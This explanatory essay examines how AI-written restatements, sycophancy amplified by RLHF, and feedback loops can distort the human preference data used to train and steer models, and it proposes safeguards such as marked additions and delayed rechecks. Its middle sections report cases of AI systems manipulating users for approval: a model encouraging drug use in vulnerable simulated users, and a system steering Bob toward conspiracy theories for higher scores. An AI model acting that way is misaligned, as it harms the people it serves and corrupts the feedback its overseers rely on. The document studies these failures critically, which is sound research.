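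Developers ask people for their views to get a check that doesn't depend on the AI. If people approve the AI's additions to those views, developers are partly checking the AI against its own output.

Not every step always happens. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study approved AI text that misrepresented them, which is evidence for the second and third steps. But if a project uses an approved text to guide one model and never trains the model that wrote it, the process stops at the fourth step. And if the additions are accurate, the process may do more good than harm.

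Someone who accepts an AI's addition without adopting it still holds their original view and may object when they see the result. If they do adopt it, they will probably be happy with the result, so a later survey won't reveal the problem. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026), a conceptual paper, argues that a belief can depend on an AI's framing even when the person feels they reached it independently.

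Removing AI-written text from the training data wouldn't solve this. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that AI may already have influenced the people who wrote the rest.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when the cycle repeats. In the model, many users estimate a quantity from their own imperfect measurements, and each tells an AI system their current estimate. The system combines the estimates and reports the result to everyone. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes what they told the system, so they count their own evidence twice. The system then learns from their overconfident estimates, and the error grows.

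The outcome depends on the product of three numbers: the number of users, the AI's trust in each user, and each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's estimate as much weight as your own. The group converges on the truth if the product is below 1, but becomes more and more confident in a false answer if it is above 1. With 100 users, a trust of 0.1 in each direction brings the product to 1.

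The model leaves out real users' ability to talk to each other and check facts. Qiu and colleagues found that the range of concepts in people's messages to ChatGPT dropped after some new versions came out, though in some cases it increased over time. These data are consistent with a feedback loop but can't show that one caused the drops.

### When do errors cancel out?

Suppose 1,000 people have their opinions restated, and each restatement is off by about 20 points on a 100-point scale, in a random direction. The average opinion will be off by about 0.6 points (20 ÷ √1,000). If every restatement also leans 5 points the same way, the average will be off by about 5 points, and adding more people won't reduce that error.

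Exaggeration pushes supporters further up the scale and opponents further down. It is harder to spot because, on an evenly split issue, the average may still be right even though the public looks more divided than it is.

Preference labels can also be biased, for example towards sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how training can magnify a small bias among raters. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 30% of its replies, and raters prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 60% of the time (odds of 1.5 to 1). In an idealised version of training, each unit of training strength multiplies the odds of an agreeing reply by 1.5. One unit raises the share of agreeing replies to 39%, and five units raise it to about 76%.

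Researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favor replies that agree with a mistaken user. When the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one, the models gave agreeing replies higher average scores than correcting replies on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

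Human raters don't always favour agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often raters in three datasets preferred the more agreeable reply and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable reply led by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, often in cases where the user was right. When users made invalid moral claims, it led by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on replies, but trailed by 2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruited raters from five countries to capture diverse values. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend partly on who the raters are and what they are asked to do.

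Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because that person may share the prompt's mistake. They have not tested this. If they are right, restatements are a difficult case, since the person who approves one is always the person it describes.

### Can a system gain by changing what people approve?

An AI system can earn more approval by serving people's existing preferences better, or by changing their preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Ordinary models of training score each action with a fixed function, but in their model the score also depends on the person's current state of mind, which the AI's actions can change.

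In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man, Bob. He dislikes them at first, so showing him the first one scores −100. But the first one also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each one after that scores +100. If the system maximizes its total score over three or more steps, its best strategy is to convert him. The system doesn't have to intend to manipulate Bob, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

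Developers could instead use only Bob's original preferences, but then he could never change his mind, even for good reasons. Or they could use his final preferences, which lets the system influence him without restriction. Carroll and colleagues consider standard RLHF closest to this last option, because people judge a reply after reading it. People also judge a restatement after reading it, so it may already have influenced them by the time they approve it.

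One paper compared eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either allowed influence people might not want or was so cautious that the system could often do nothing useful. Another paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), uses the term "preference laundering" for cases where a system's own objectives become part of what its users want.

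*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that this incentive can shape a real model's behaviour. The researchers trained a small Llama model on positive and negative feedback from simulated users. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour, such as drug use, in users who would reward it for doing so. It did this even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and still gave the others appropriate advice. But another AI model played the users, and the descriptions of the vulnerable ones hinted that they were gullible, which made them easier to identify.

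The evidence from real users is weaker. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more positive ratings than usual. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The high ratings don't prove that Claude had changed what these people wanted, since some may have liked having decisions made for them.

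### Isn't changing minds what advisers are for?

Teachers and therapists change people's views, and many people go to them for that reason. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about educational and therapeutic AI, where influence may be the main benefit. An assistant that never changed anyone's opinions would often be useless.

They also argue that the mathematics doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose the system gives Bob piano lessons instead of conspiracy theories, and he hates the first lesson but loves the rest. The scores could be the same in both cases, yet most people would be glad that the system kept giving him lessons.

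This is a good defence of influence, but not of a misleading record. If an adviser changes a client's mind, an honest record shows that the client adopted the view after the adviser suggested it. A restatement that begins "so what you mean is" leaves that out. Anyone who later relies on the record can't judge whether the influence was fair, because they don't know there was any. An AI that helps people work out their views should therefore be free to suggest ideas, as long as the record shows which ones it suggested.

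### What would a better procedure look like?

Suppose researchers want to know how people think a chatbot should behave. They could ask in five steps:

1. **Own words first.** The participant answers before the AI offers any wording. Suppose they write, "It shouldn't lecture people."
2. **Verbatim quotation.** The AI quotes that sentence exactly, and the researchers keep it with anything the participant approves later.
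3. **Marked additions.** If the AI suggests a reason, it says that the participant didn't give one and that the suggestion is its own.
4. **Contrasting restatements.** The AI offers at least two different reasons, such as "because adults should make their own choices" and "because people stop listening when you lecture them". The participant can choose either, both or neither. The choice matters, because a chatbot following the second reason might still try to change people's minds more gently.
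5. **A delayed recheck.** A week or more later, the researchers ask the original question again without showing the approved text.

The delayed recheck has the closest experimental support. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two shopping chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on feedback given after seeing simulated outcomes. In both cases, the training feedback came from an AI model standing in for people. Then 200 people each used one of the chatbots to look for a product that met a requirement, such as 8K resolution. They rated the chatbot out of 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

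| How the developers trained the chatbot | First rating | Second rating | Regretted their decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| On immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| On feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so immediate approval didn't show which chatbot had served people better. But the buyers learned a relevant fact between the two ratings, and someone who answers the same question again a week later usually won't have learned one.

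A recheck also needs a comparison group, because people change their answers even when no AI is involved. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. On average, people departed from their usual answer to the same case about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was difficult. So if 15% of participants gave a different answer at the recheck, that alone wouldn't show that the restatement had misled them. Researchers could compare all the participants who saw a restatement with people who had only seen their own words quoted back.

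Giving the same answer when asked again doesn't prove that the view was the participant's own to begin with. The changes in moral judgement that Teng and colleagues measured were still there after two weeks, so a recheck at that point would have confirmed the new views. A recheck can catch people who said "yes" without meaning it, but probably not those who have adopted what the AI added.

The evidence for the other four steps is indirect and comes from research on related questions. Writing first preserves the person's own account, but it may not make them more critical of the AI's version, since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study wrote first and still usually preferred the AI's version. The advice to quote people exactly comes from police interviewing, where trials haven't isolated its effect.

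Zindulka and colleagues found that people often forget which ideas came from an AI, so marking the AI's additions should help. The marks should stay in the saved record so the participant can check them later. They also show people exactly which words to question, which a general warning about AI does not.

Showing people two contrasting restatements adapts the opposite-restatement test, in which each person sees only one. Seeing both makes it clear that the first isn't the only possible reading, but some people may still pick whichever sounds better. Researchers should vary the order in case people favour the first option.

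These precautions would be excessive for tidying a customer list, where marking the addition may be enough. They make more sense when people's answers will be used to train a model or set a policy. If a participant's two answers differ, researchers should keep both and ask what changed, because the later answer might reflect careful thought or just tiredness.
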